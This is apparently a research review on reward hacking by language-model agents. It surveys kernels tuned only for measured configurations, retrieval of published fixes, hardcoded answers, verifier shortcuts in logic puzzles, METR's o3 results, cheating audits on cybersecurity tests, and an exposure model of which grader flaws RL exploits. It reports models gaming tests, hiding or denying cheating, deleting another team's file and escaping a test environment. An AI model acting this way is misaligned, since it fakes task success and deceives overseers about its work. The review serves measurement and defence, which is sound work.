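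### Kernels that are fast only in the test

Even an accurate clock times the kernel only under the conditions the designer chose. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) examines whether kernels that win under those conditions are still faster under others.

The study used 22 tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. In each search, one of three language models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.5) tried to improve a starter kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. Each round, the model received the best kernel so far with detailed measurements and proposed a new version. The search program timed the new version on three configurations and kept it only if the score rose. A configuration is a combination of settings, such as the size of the problem or the cryptographic standard. Gallego held back one more configuration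 and tested the final kernel on it once. None of the prompts included instructions to game the test, and the task descriptions required kernels that worked for any configuration.

Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starter on the measured configurations. In 16 of the 53, or 30%, the gain didn't carry over to the held-out configuration.

Nine of those 16 kernels had a fast route for the measured settings and a neglected one for everything else. In one cryptographic task, a setting called the degree was 2 in every measured configuration and 3 in the held-out one. Opus 4.7 wrote a special route for degree 2. Its kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starter in the search, but ran at 90% of the starter's speed on the held-out configuration. The task description forbade hard-coding such settings, but the kernel technically complied because it read the degree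 before choosing a route.

Two kernels gave wrong answers on a route that the search had never run. One, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 36.5 times as fast as the starter but contained a constant that was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

Three others used a method that suited little besides the measured data. In one task, which sorts numbers into buckets, the numbers were spread evenly in the search but very unevenly in the held-out test, and Gemini's kernel fell from 6.87 times the starter's speed to 1.02 times. The last two of the 16 were harmless. Their improvements were real, but the held-out configuration already used nearly all of the chip's memory bandwidth, which left no room for a gain.

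The remaining failure mode in Gallego's study produced kernels that passed. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four winning kernels contained a special code path for it. Gallego then ran new searches on these tasks with and without the leaked details. The special code paths that depended on the leak disappeared when the details were removed. The pass rate barely changed, at seven of nine kernels with the leak and eight of nine without it, but one GPT-5.5 kernel fell from 2.31 times the starter's speed to 0.68 times.

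### Gaming or overfitting?

Gallego separates gaming from ordinary overfitting by what the kernel's behaviour depends on. A kernel games the test if it treats configurations differently according to which one is running, either through an explicit check or because its structure favours the measured one. It overfits if it doesn't distinguish between configurations but uses a method that happens to suit the measured data, and then underperforms on a held-out configuration where a gain was possible. Every verdict must cite specific code and the measurements that show where the gain arose. The model's written reasoning can support a verdict but isn't necessary, so the distinction doesn't depend on intent.

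By these rules, 11 of the 16 failures were gaming. Adding the four kernels that used leaked details brings the total to 15 of the 53 winners, or 28%.

The boundary of what counts as gaming is fairly soft. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assigned the verdicts, and a second language model that had not seen them agreed on 15 of 21. One disagreement was about a kernel in which Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine. In the measured configurations, each thread used the routine three times, and the kernel ran twice as fast as the starter. In the held-out configuration, each thread used it 15 times, which overloaded the chip's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at about a third of the starter's speed. Gallego counts this as gaming, but overfitting seems the more natural description, because the code did not check for the configuration and the model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out one.

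The exact rates are uncertain because Gallego ran only one search for each pair of model and task. When Gallego repeated three of the Opus searches, the one on the degree-2 task again produced a kernel that ran at 89% of the starter's speed on the held-out configuration, but it used a different shortcut. None of the repeats produced the kernel with the rewritten routine.

### Why three configurations are too few

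Gallego also proves a bound on how far a search like this can inflate a score. Suppose the grader draws *N* configurations at random, scores can vary over a range *B*, and the search receives *k* bits of feedback. Then, except with probability *β*, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

*r* = *B* × √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / 2*N*).

If the model learns only whether each new kernel beat the last, ten rounds give a *k* of 10. With three configurations and *β* at 5%, *r* is then 1.33*B*, which is wider than the whole range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real searches returned far more feedback, including exact speeds, so they would need about 67,000 by the same formula.

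This is a worst-case guarantee, and most of the kernels in the study generalised. But Gallego proves that a program that can recognise configurations can inflate its score at the rate the formula allows, up to a constant factor.

A held-out test can be much smaller, because the search gets no feedback from it, but the model must not be able to guess its settings. Cryptographic standards make poor held-out settings because they are few and public. Even without the leaked details, GPT-5.5 wrote a special route for one standard width, although that kernel handled every width well. Unusual sizes work better. Gallego used held-out sizes of 192 and 1,536 to catch two GPT-5.5 kernels with special routes for power-of-two sizes such as 256 and 1,024. The held-out test must also measure speed, because most kernels with a neglected route still gave correct answers.

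Other studies report very different rates, partly because they define reward hacking differently. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) counts any optimisation that improves the public score without improving results on hidden tasks. By that standard, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench were reward hacking. Across the study's experiments, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The definition would also include Gallego's two harmless kernels and any unintentional overfitting.

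In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), two LLM judges examined 453 fast kernels that had already passed hidden tests, and they agreed on flagging only six. Two of the six were legitimate tuning for particular sizes. The surviving exploits relied on the benchmark's fixed dimensions. The hidden tests varied the input values and weren't designed to catch that kind of exploit.

### Clues from dates

Agents can also exploit dates, because software in a test environment may be newer than the problem it is supposed to contain. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a case from SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real bugs from public software projects. Jain works for Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding models.

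The task came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a tool for processing data files. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the test environment. The environment was built after the bug was fixed, so that copy worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the published fix instead of working one out.

Jain gives only this one example of a version clue, but finds that copying published fixes is common. An AI auditor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's own saved history. Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from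 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Cursor has a commercial interest here, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The figures suggest that Opus 4.8 didn't need most of the fixes it looked up. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, then retrieval accounted for about 55 points of its 87% score, yet the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off the sources.

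Cursor's repair removes the places where an agent could find the answer, but the agent could still infer from the newer copy of jq that an answer exists. To remove that clue too, the designer would have to install the version of jq that was current when the bug was reported.

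## Which grader quirks do models exploit, and how often?

Language models get their scores more often from unit tests, answer checkers or LLM judges than from a clock. Models have exploited quirks in all three, and the designers usually had a sensible reason for leaving those quirks in place.

### Visible unit tests

A unit test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the expected output. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests consist of three lists with their sorted versions. If the agent can read the tests, it could write a function that recognises those three lists and returns the stored answers. The function would pass every test but would not sort any other list.

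Programmers call this hardcoding. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, tested commercial coding agents for hardcoding and similar shortcuts. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by those two and Google's Gemini CLI.

Showing tests to an agent is riskier than showing them to a human programmer. Programmers routinely read tests to learn what their code should do, and those who have to use the code afterwards gain nothing by hardcoding the answers. An agent that earns its reward as soon as the tests pass has no such reason to avoid hardcoding. SWE-bench also keeps test files where the agent can read them. Thaman copied that arrangement in the standard version of his benchmark to reproduce common practice, and he planted no extra weaknesses.

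Evaluators create other openings when they allow something for convenience, such as the internet access that let agents copy published fixes in Cursor's audit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found agents doing much the same on another version of SWE-bench, where it had allowed internet access so that they could install the software packages the tasks required.

### Answer checkers

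Much of models' reasoning training uses questions whose answers a program can check. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied one such program for logic puzzles about trains.

Each puzzle describes some trains and the cars they pull, including details such as the cars' colours, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short general rule that explains the labels. It writes the rule as a logic program, which consists of facts and if-then statements. In a tiny example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A correct answer would be

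`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red.

Some models listed the eastbound trains by name (`eastbound(train0).` and so on) instead of finding a rule. Such a list passed because the checker ran each answer only on the puzzle's own trains and accepted it if it labeled every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. GPT-5 once made its list look like a rule, under which a train was eastbound if it had any of several individually named cars.

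Checking only the labels made sense because a checker can't just compare the answer with a reference solution. The same rule can be written in many ways, with the conditions in another order or with different variable names. Testing what a rule does is standard practice in the field. The weakness was that the trains' arbitrary names are enough to pick out the right trains.

Helff and colleagues exposed the lists by checking each answer twice. For the second check, they renamed the puzzle's trains and cars but kept the colours and other properties. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second.

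Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The results for three OpenAI models at the hardest level show how much the shortcut can distort a benchmark. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the score the ordinary checker alone would have produced.

| Model | General rules | Shortcuts | Score with the ordinary checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | about 50% |
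| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | about 77% |

The ordinary checker would have put the three models in exactly the wrong order.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to RL on automatically checked answers, but their comparison of models is only weak evidence for this. No model trained without such RL used the shortcut, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it. GPT-5 nano alone produced nearly three quarters of all the shortcuts. They also had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

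Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, identically except that one got its reward from the ordinary checker and the other from the checker with new names. After about 250 steps, the first copy's score on the ordinary checker kept climbing while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy never developed a gap. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that changing only the checker can produce the gap.

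### LLM judges

An LLM judge can grade work that has no single right answer, such as a friendly explanation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), describes a quirk in one such grader. One of OpenAI's reward models, a neural network that scores a model's replies during training, favoured replies that mentioned goblins.

Nobody would have thought to guard against this, because a goblin in a reply breaks no rule and doesn't make the answer wrong, and a person reading a few replies might find it charming. But if replies with goblins score slightly higher on average, RL will make goblins more common whether or not they suit the subject.

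Preferences like this are also hard to find by inspection. A designer can read the code of a unit test or an answer checker and may spot the flaw, but a neural network's preferences show up only in its scores. Suppose a judge compares pairs of replies that are identical except that one mentions a goblin, and it prefers the goblin reply 52% of the time. Someone who looked at a few dozen pairs couldn't tell this judge from a neutral one. It takes about 2,500 pairs for the 2-point excess to reach two standard errors. That is a lot for a person to review, though a training run can easily include that many.

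### METR's results for o3

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported some of the first measured rates of reward hacking by language-model agents. The rates are for an early version of OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since replaced, but METR's methods and the problems it ran into are still relevant.

METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which covers a wide range of software work, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of difficult AI research problems. The RE-Bench rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. In one of METR's examples, o3 redefined what it means for two results to be equal, so that the grader's comparison always came out true.

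METR thinks the gap may exist because agents on RE-Bench could see the entire scoring function. That made the function easier to exploit and may have prompted them to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

METR also had to detect hacking differently in the two sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores. Where it found hacking, it read every run on that group of tasks and found many more attempts, a lot of which had failed and so hadn't earned a high score. Many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest solution. On HCAST, METR had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the runs and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

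METR then tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two genuine hacks, the language model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate animal populations. If the two methods miss hacks independently, multiplying their counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR found. But the numbers are tiny, and the methods probably don't miss hacks independently, because both could easily miss a hack that doesn't raise the score and that the agent never mentions.

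o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. METR showed it one of its own plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On one RE-Bench task, METR also tried adding instructions such as not to cheat, with 20 runs for each version. They made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. Even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, it did so in 14 of 20.

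People who tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a way similar to the models. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did so.

### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Thaman ran 13 models on the same tasks with the same tools, which makes their cheating rates easier to compare. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. He scored cheating separately from success because an agent can cheat and still produce the right answer. The model o3 had both the second-highest cheating rate, 11.8%, and the second-highest success rate.

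A model with a rate of 0% here may still cheat occasionally. Each model's rate comes from about 275 scored steps and chains of steps. A model that exploited flaws 1.3% of the time would still show a rate of 0% about 3% of the time, so Thaman gives 1.3% as the upper limit for the two Claude models. He also treats all the rates as lower bounds, since his automatic rules detect only known kinds of exploit.

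The clean record also disappeared when the tasks got harder. Thaman made a difficult version of each task with up to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more distractions, but kept the available exploits the same. A successful honest run typically took 23 tool calls on the harder version, up from 12. These are the rates for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
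|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

No model's rate fell on the hard tasks. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable by themselves, but the pattern across all 13 models is very unlikely to be chance.

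The two DeepSeek models share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by RL, and R1-Zero's exploit rate was far higher on all four families of tasks. The later training differed in other ways too, so this is strong evidence that later training caused the gap, but weaker evidence that RL did.

When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits became much more common in chains of five or more steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see, so the agent could no longer confirm its own work. This result and METR's suggestion that agents hack more when they can see the scorer could both be true, though they seem to conflict. An agent might take a shortcut because a visible scorer makes cheating easier, or because a hidden check makes honest work less certain to score well.

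### Planted exploits

METR and Thaman had to work out afterwards whether an agent had cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this by planting exploits in advance. It adapts Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a terminal.

The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which applied it to text-based games. The designer puts a layer of software, called a wrapper, around an existing environment. Every action the agent takes goes through the wrapper, which can also add new things for the agent to see and do, such as a hidden file containing the solution. The original reward stays the same. For each planted exploit *h*, the designer writes a function of the agent's current observation and its next action:

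*h*(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

For example, a check returns 1 if the agent opens the solution file, so no human or language model has to interpret the agent's motives. The designer can also put the same exploit into many tasks to measure how often agents use it.

But the function only detects exploits the designer has planted, so an agent that used an unplanned flaw would look honest. A planted file may also be a more obvious temptation than anything in a real environment, and a capable model might recognise it as bait and leave it alone. Casinos face a similar limitation when they send in undercover players to test their dealers.

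### Audits of cybersecurity tests

Some of the highest rates come from cybersecurity tests in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit by the security company Dreadnode, which ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and examined all 1,518 runs individually.

Under the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. All but one of the models cheated, and some passed up to five times as many tasks as they solved without cheating.

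The other two prompts prohibited cheating, one briefly and the other with a list of forbidden acts and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Dreadnode's measure of the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5%. Even under the strictest prompt, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the prohibition increased cheating in four models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly banned. None of the prompts told the models to cheat. AISI used a language model to read each run, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

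The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. With 475 runs per model, each of these rates has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three could easily be due to chance. Most of the models didn't admit to cheating when AISI asked them afterwards.

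GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating, and METR considers none of these values reliable.

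### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test material private so that developers can't train on it.

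OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 16.6% to 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights. The two highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

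Each scenario counts for a twenty-fifth of the score, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%. The rates for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are close to that, so these models could be cheating consistently in one scenario or occasionally in many. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate is too high to come from a single scenario. It corresponds to cheating nearly every time in 16 of the 25 scenarios, or less often in more of them.

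Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the upper end is close to the 8.0% measured for Gemini 4 Neon. The order of models with similar rates therefore means little, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for these margins to explain.

Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

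### Why the rates can't be compared directly

The measured cheating rate was at least 30% for o3 on RE-Bench and 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a different test. The two tests define cheating differently, give agents different opportunities to cheat, and don't catch it equally well, so the gap between the rates isn't good evidence that agents have improved enormously.

The next table sets out what each tester counted.

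| Source | What counted as cheating | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Exploiting the scorer or subverting the task, including failed attempts | All runs |
| Thaman | Any of six categories of exploit | Scored steps and chains |
| Kouremetis | Getting the flag by means such as published solutions or the test system's own files | Passing runs, for the 37.1% figure |
| AISI | Leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule | All runs |
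| Gray Swan | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios |

Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include bad behaviour that doesn't require exploiting a quirk in a grader. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. METR's definition also covers attempts to find answers that don't exist. On one programming task, o3 often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit in training, but admits that it isn't clear whether looking for a nonexistent file is really cheating.

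The cheating rate for a single set of runs can vary widely depending on which runs are counted. In Dreadnode's audit, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but passes with cheating made up only about 15% of all runs under the ordinary prompt. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of that gap must come from counting all logs rather than only successes, and the models also differed.

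The opportunity to exploit graders varies just as much. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for terminal agents by telling three language models to look for ways to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. They couldn't see the grader's code, so agents that can see it might find more.

If false alarms are rare, a measured rate is roughly the product of three numbers:

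measured rate = share of runs with an opening × share of openings the agent takes × share of those cases the tester detects.

Suppose an agent exploits half of the openings it gets. On a benchmark where 22% of tasks have an opening and the tester catches 80% of cheating, its measured cheating rate is 0.22 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8.8%. With the same behavior, its measured rate is 50% on a benchmark with a planted exploit in every task and a wrapper that catches every use.

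A tester can hold the first and third numbers roughly constant by running many models on the same tasks, as Thaman and Gray Swan do, so comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons between tests. They are still imperfect, because a more capable model may notice openings that a weaker one misses, or cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

### Better behaviour or harder-to-see exploits?

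Some newer models cheat less than earlier ones on the same test. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. On Thaman's standard tasks, the rate was 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The simplest explanation is that developers have trained their models to cheat less. Reward hacking annoys customers, so companies have a commercial reason to reduce it. Other testers have also found little cheating by recent OpenAI models. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, reports that a test of GPT-6 Astra on real coding tasks flagged 16 suspected cases of cheating and cleared the model in all 16. Newer models may also follow rules more closely. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in 2025, while the strictest prompt in Dreadnode's 2026 audit cut the propensity to cheat by about three quarters. The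 tasks and prompts differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The other explanation is that models still cheat, but in ways that testers find harder to see. METR warned about this in 2025. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it reward hacking, training favours any hack that the monitor misses. METR cites experiments at OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes switched to cheating that was harder to detect.

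Several of the results above fit this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide what it had done in METR's tests. Under Dreadnode's stricter prompts, the cheating that remained shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning would also miss the 28% of Thaman's exploit episodes that came without a rationale. The fall from 14.1% to 4.1% between the two Claude models could have occurred without any change in behaviour if Gray Swan detected every case of cheating by the first model but only 29% by the second. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely when cheating leaves visible damage, such as a deleted file, but is easier to imagine when the main evidence is what the model writes.

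A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It advises reading the results alongside the limits of OpenAI's monitoring and the evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

Tests that don't depend on the model's own account can help separate the two explanations. Helff and colleagues' renamed puzzles detect a list of trains even when the model has disguised it as a rule, and a wrapper records that an agent opened a planted file whether or not the agent mentions it. If models with low exploit rates on monitored tests also did well on these checks, particularly on unfamiliar exploits, that would be good evidence of better behaviour. If they did badly, the low rates would more likely be due to the monitors.

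For now, the large differences within Gray Swan's benchmark probably reflect real differences in how readily models take obvious shortcuts. These differences are much weaker evidence about rare or subtle exploits, and a rate doesn't show how serious the worst case was. Faisal recounts a serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under evaluation got out of their test environment and reached an outside company's systems.

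## Why is one flaw found and another missed?

A grader can have a dozen flaws, and a model trained against it may exploit only one. Benchmark rates show how often models exploit graders, but not which flaw a particular model will find or why it misses others that look easier.

Models find a flaw either by trial and reinforcement, which needs no understanding, or by reasoning about what the grader probably checks. The Brute used roughly the first method in Atari games, and Tim Dierks used the second on his opponent's generator. Trial and reinforcement can't find a flaw that the model almost never stumbles on, even if the grader would reliably reward it. Reasoning is likely to miss a flaw the task gives no clue to, such as a reward model's preference for goblins.

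### Exposure

Some LLM judges accept absurd answers to maths problems, such as a lone "{" or just the words "Thought process:". In earlier research, one judge often accepted such answers in tests, but a model trained against it didn't exploit them. A model did exploit a fine-tuned version of that judge, even though this version was more accurate.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this by pointing out that testing a judge shows only what it accepts. A pattern earns nothing unless the policy also produces it. They call the share of responses that contain a pattern its propensity, and multiply it by the judge's false-positive rate to get the pattern's exposure:

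exposure = responses per training step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards that a pattern yields per step at the start of training. Suppose a policy generates 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes the judge 61% of the time yields 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time yields about 2.3. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second pattern, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first one sooner.

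### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 14 kinds of empty answer known to fool judges. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses the model produced on its own matched any of these kinds, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given out fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step.

The researchers therefore planted the patterns to test whether propensity itself makes a difference. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model. A pattern that was common in one version was thus rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rate for it stayed the same.

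They then ran RL for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward. Each step used 32 problems and eight answers per problem. A separate checker, which had no effect on the reward, recorded which answers were really correct. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs with seven judges. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of propensity and false-positive rate. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it was highest on neither factor. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation.

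The false-positive rate did much better at predicting whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. The false-positive rate probably does well here because many patterns almost never pass, which is enough to rule them out. Exposure is most useful for choosing among the patterns that do pass.

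In most of these runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two planted patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate pointed to the other. The table gives one run for each pair.

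| Pattern | Share of responses | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority that the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Claim that the answer can be proved, without the proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| | | | | |
| A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| | | | | |
| Claim that the answer can be proved, without the proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
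| Text posing as a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

The top pair is the 2% and 1% case worked out above. The researchers planted the patterns at those rates, but the fine-tuned model produced the rarer one only about half as often as planned, which widened the gap in exposure. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four runs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong in the other two.

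Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would start. In the 12 runs, the winning pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time it needs to take hold. The data fitted this closely, and exploitation began at a step of about 280 divided by the exposure. In the six later runs, it began at 62% to 73% of the step this formula predicts, because the winning patterns grew faster once training started to reinforce them.

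These results also explain why, on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the original did so on 13%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is thus a poor guide to how it will grade strange ones.

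### Why another flaw can take over later

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In four runs, the pattern that the policy did not exploit first had the higher false-positive rate. In three of those runs, that pattern had replaced the first one by step 300.

The RL method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), explains why. It has the policy answer each problem several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. At first the judge accepts only about a fifth of the answers, so patterns that pass 61% and 90% of the time are both well above average. The 61% pattern is reinforced faster because the policy produces it more often. Once it fills most of each group, the average approaches 61%, and producing more of it brings little gain. The 90% pattern is still well above average, so it can spread if the policy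 still produces it occasionally.

This last condition can depend on luck. Lyu and colleagues ran the top pair in the table twice. In one run, the 90% pattern took hold 20 steps after the winner. In the other run, the policy had stopped producing it by then, so the weaker exploit remained.

Blocking one pattern did not stop another from winning. In two runs, the researchers repeated the training with a rule that rejected the original winner, and a different pattern took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. In two others, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the original winner still won. Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern came up often but was hardly better than an ordinary answer, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time when it was already accepting 26% of the policy's answers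 overall.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues ran the same judges and starting policies on hard and easy problems. The original model had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, exploitation appeared only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it appear only on the easy ones. Some patterns didn't spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4.

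The cause seems to be how GRPO turns rewards into training signals. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers to a problem, giving 1 to each accepted answer and 0 to the rest. The average reward is *q*, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the signal for an accepted answer, called its advantage, is

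(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but 0.54 if the judge accepts six. On hard problems, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one rewarded, so training reinforces it more strongly than on easy problems, where several genuine solutions are also rewarded. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on training when the problem was hard.

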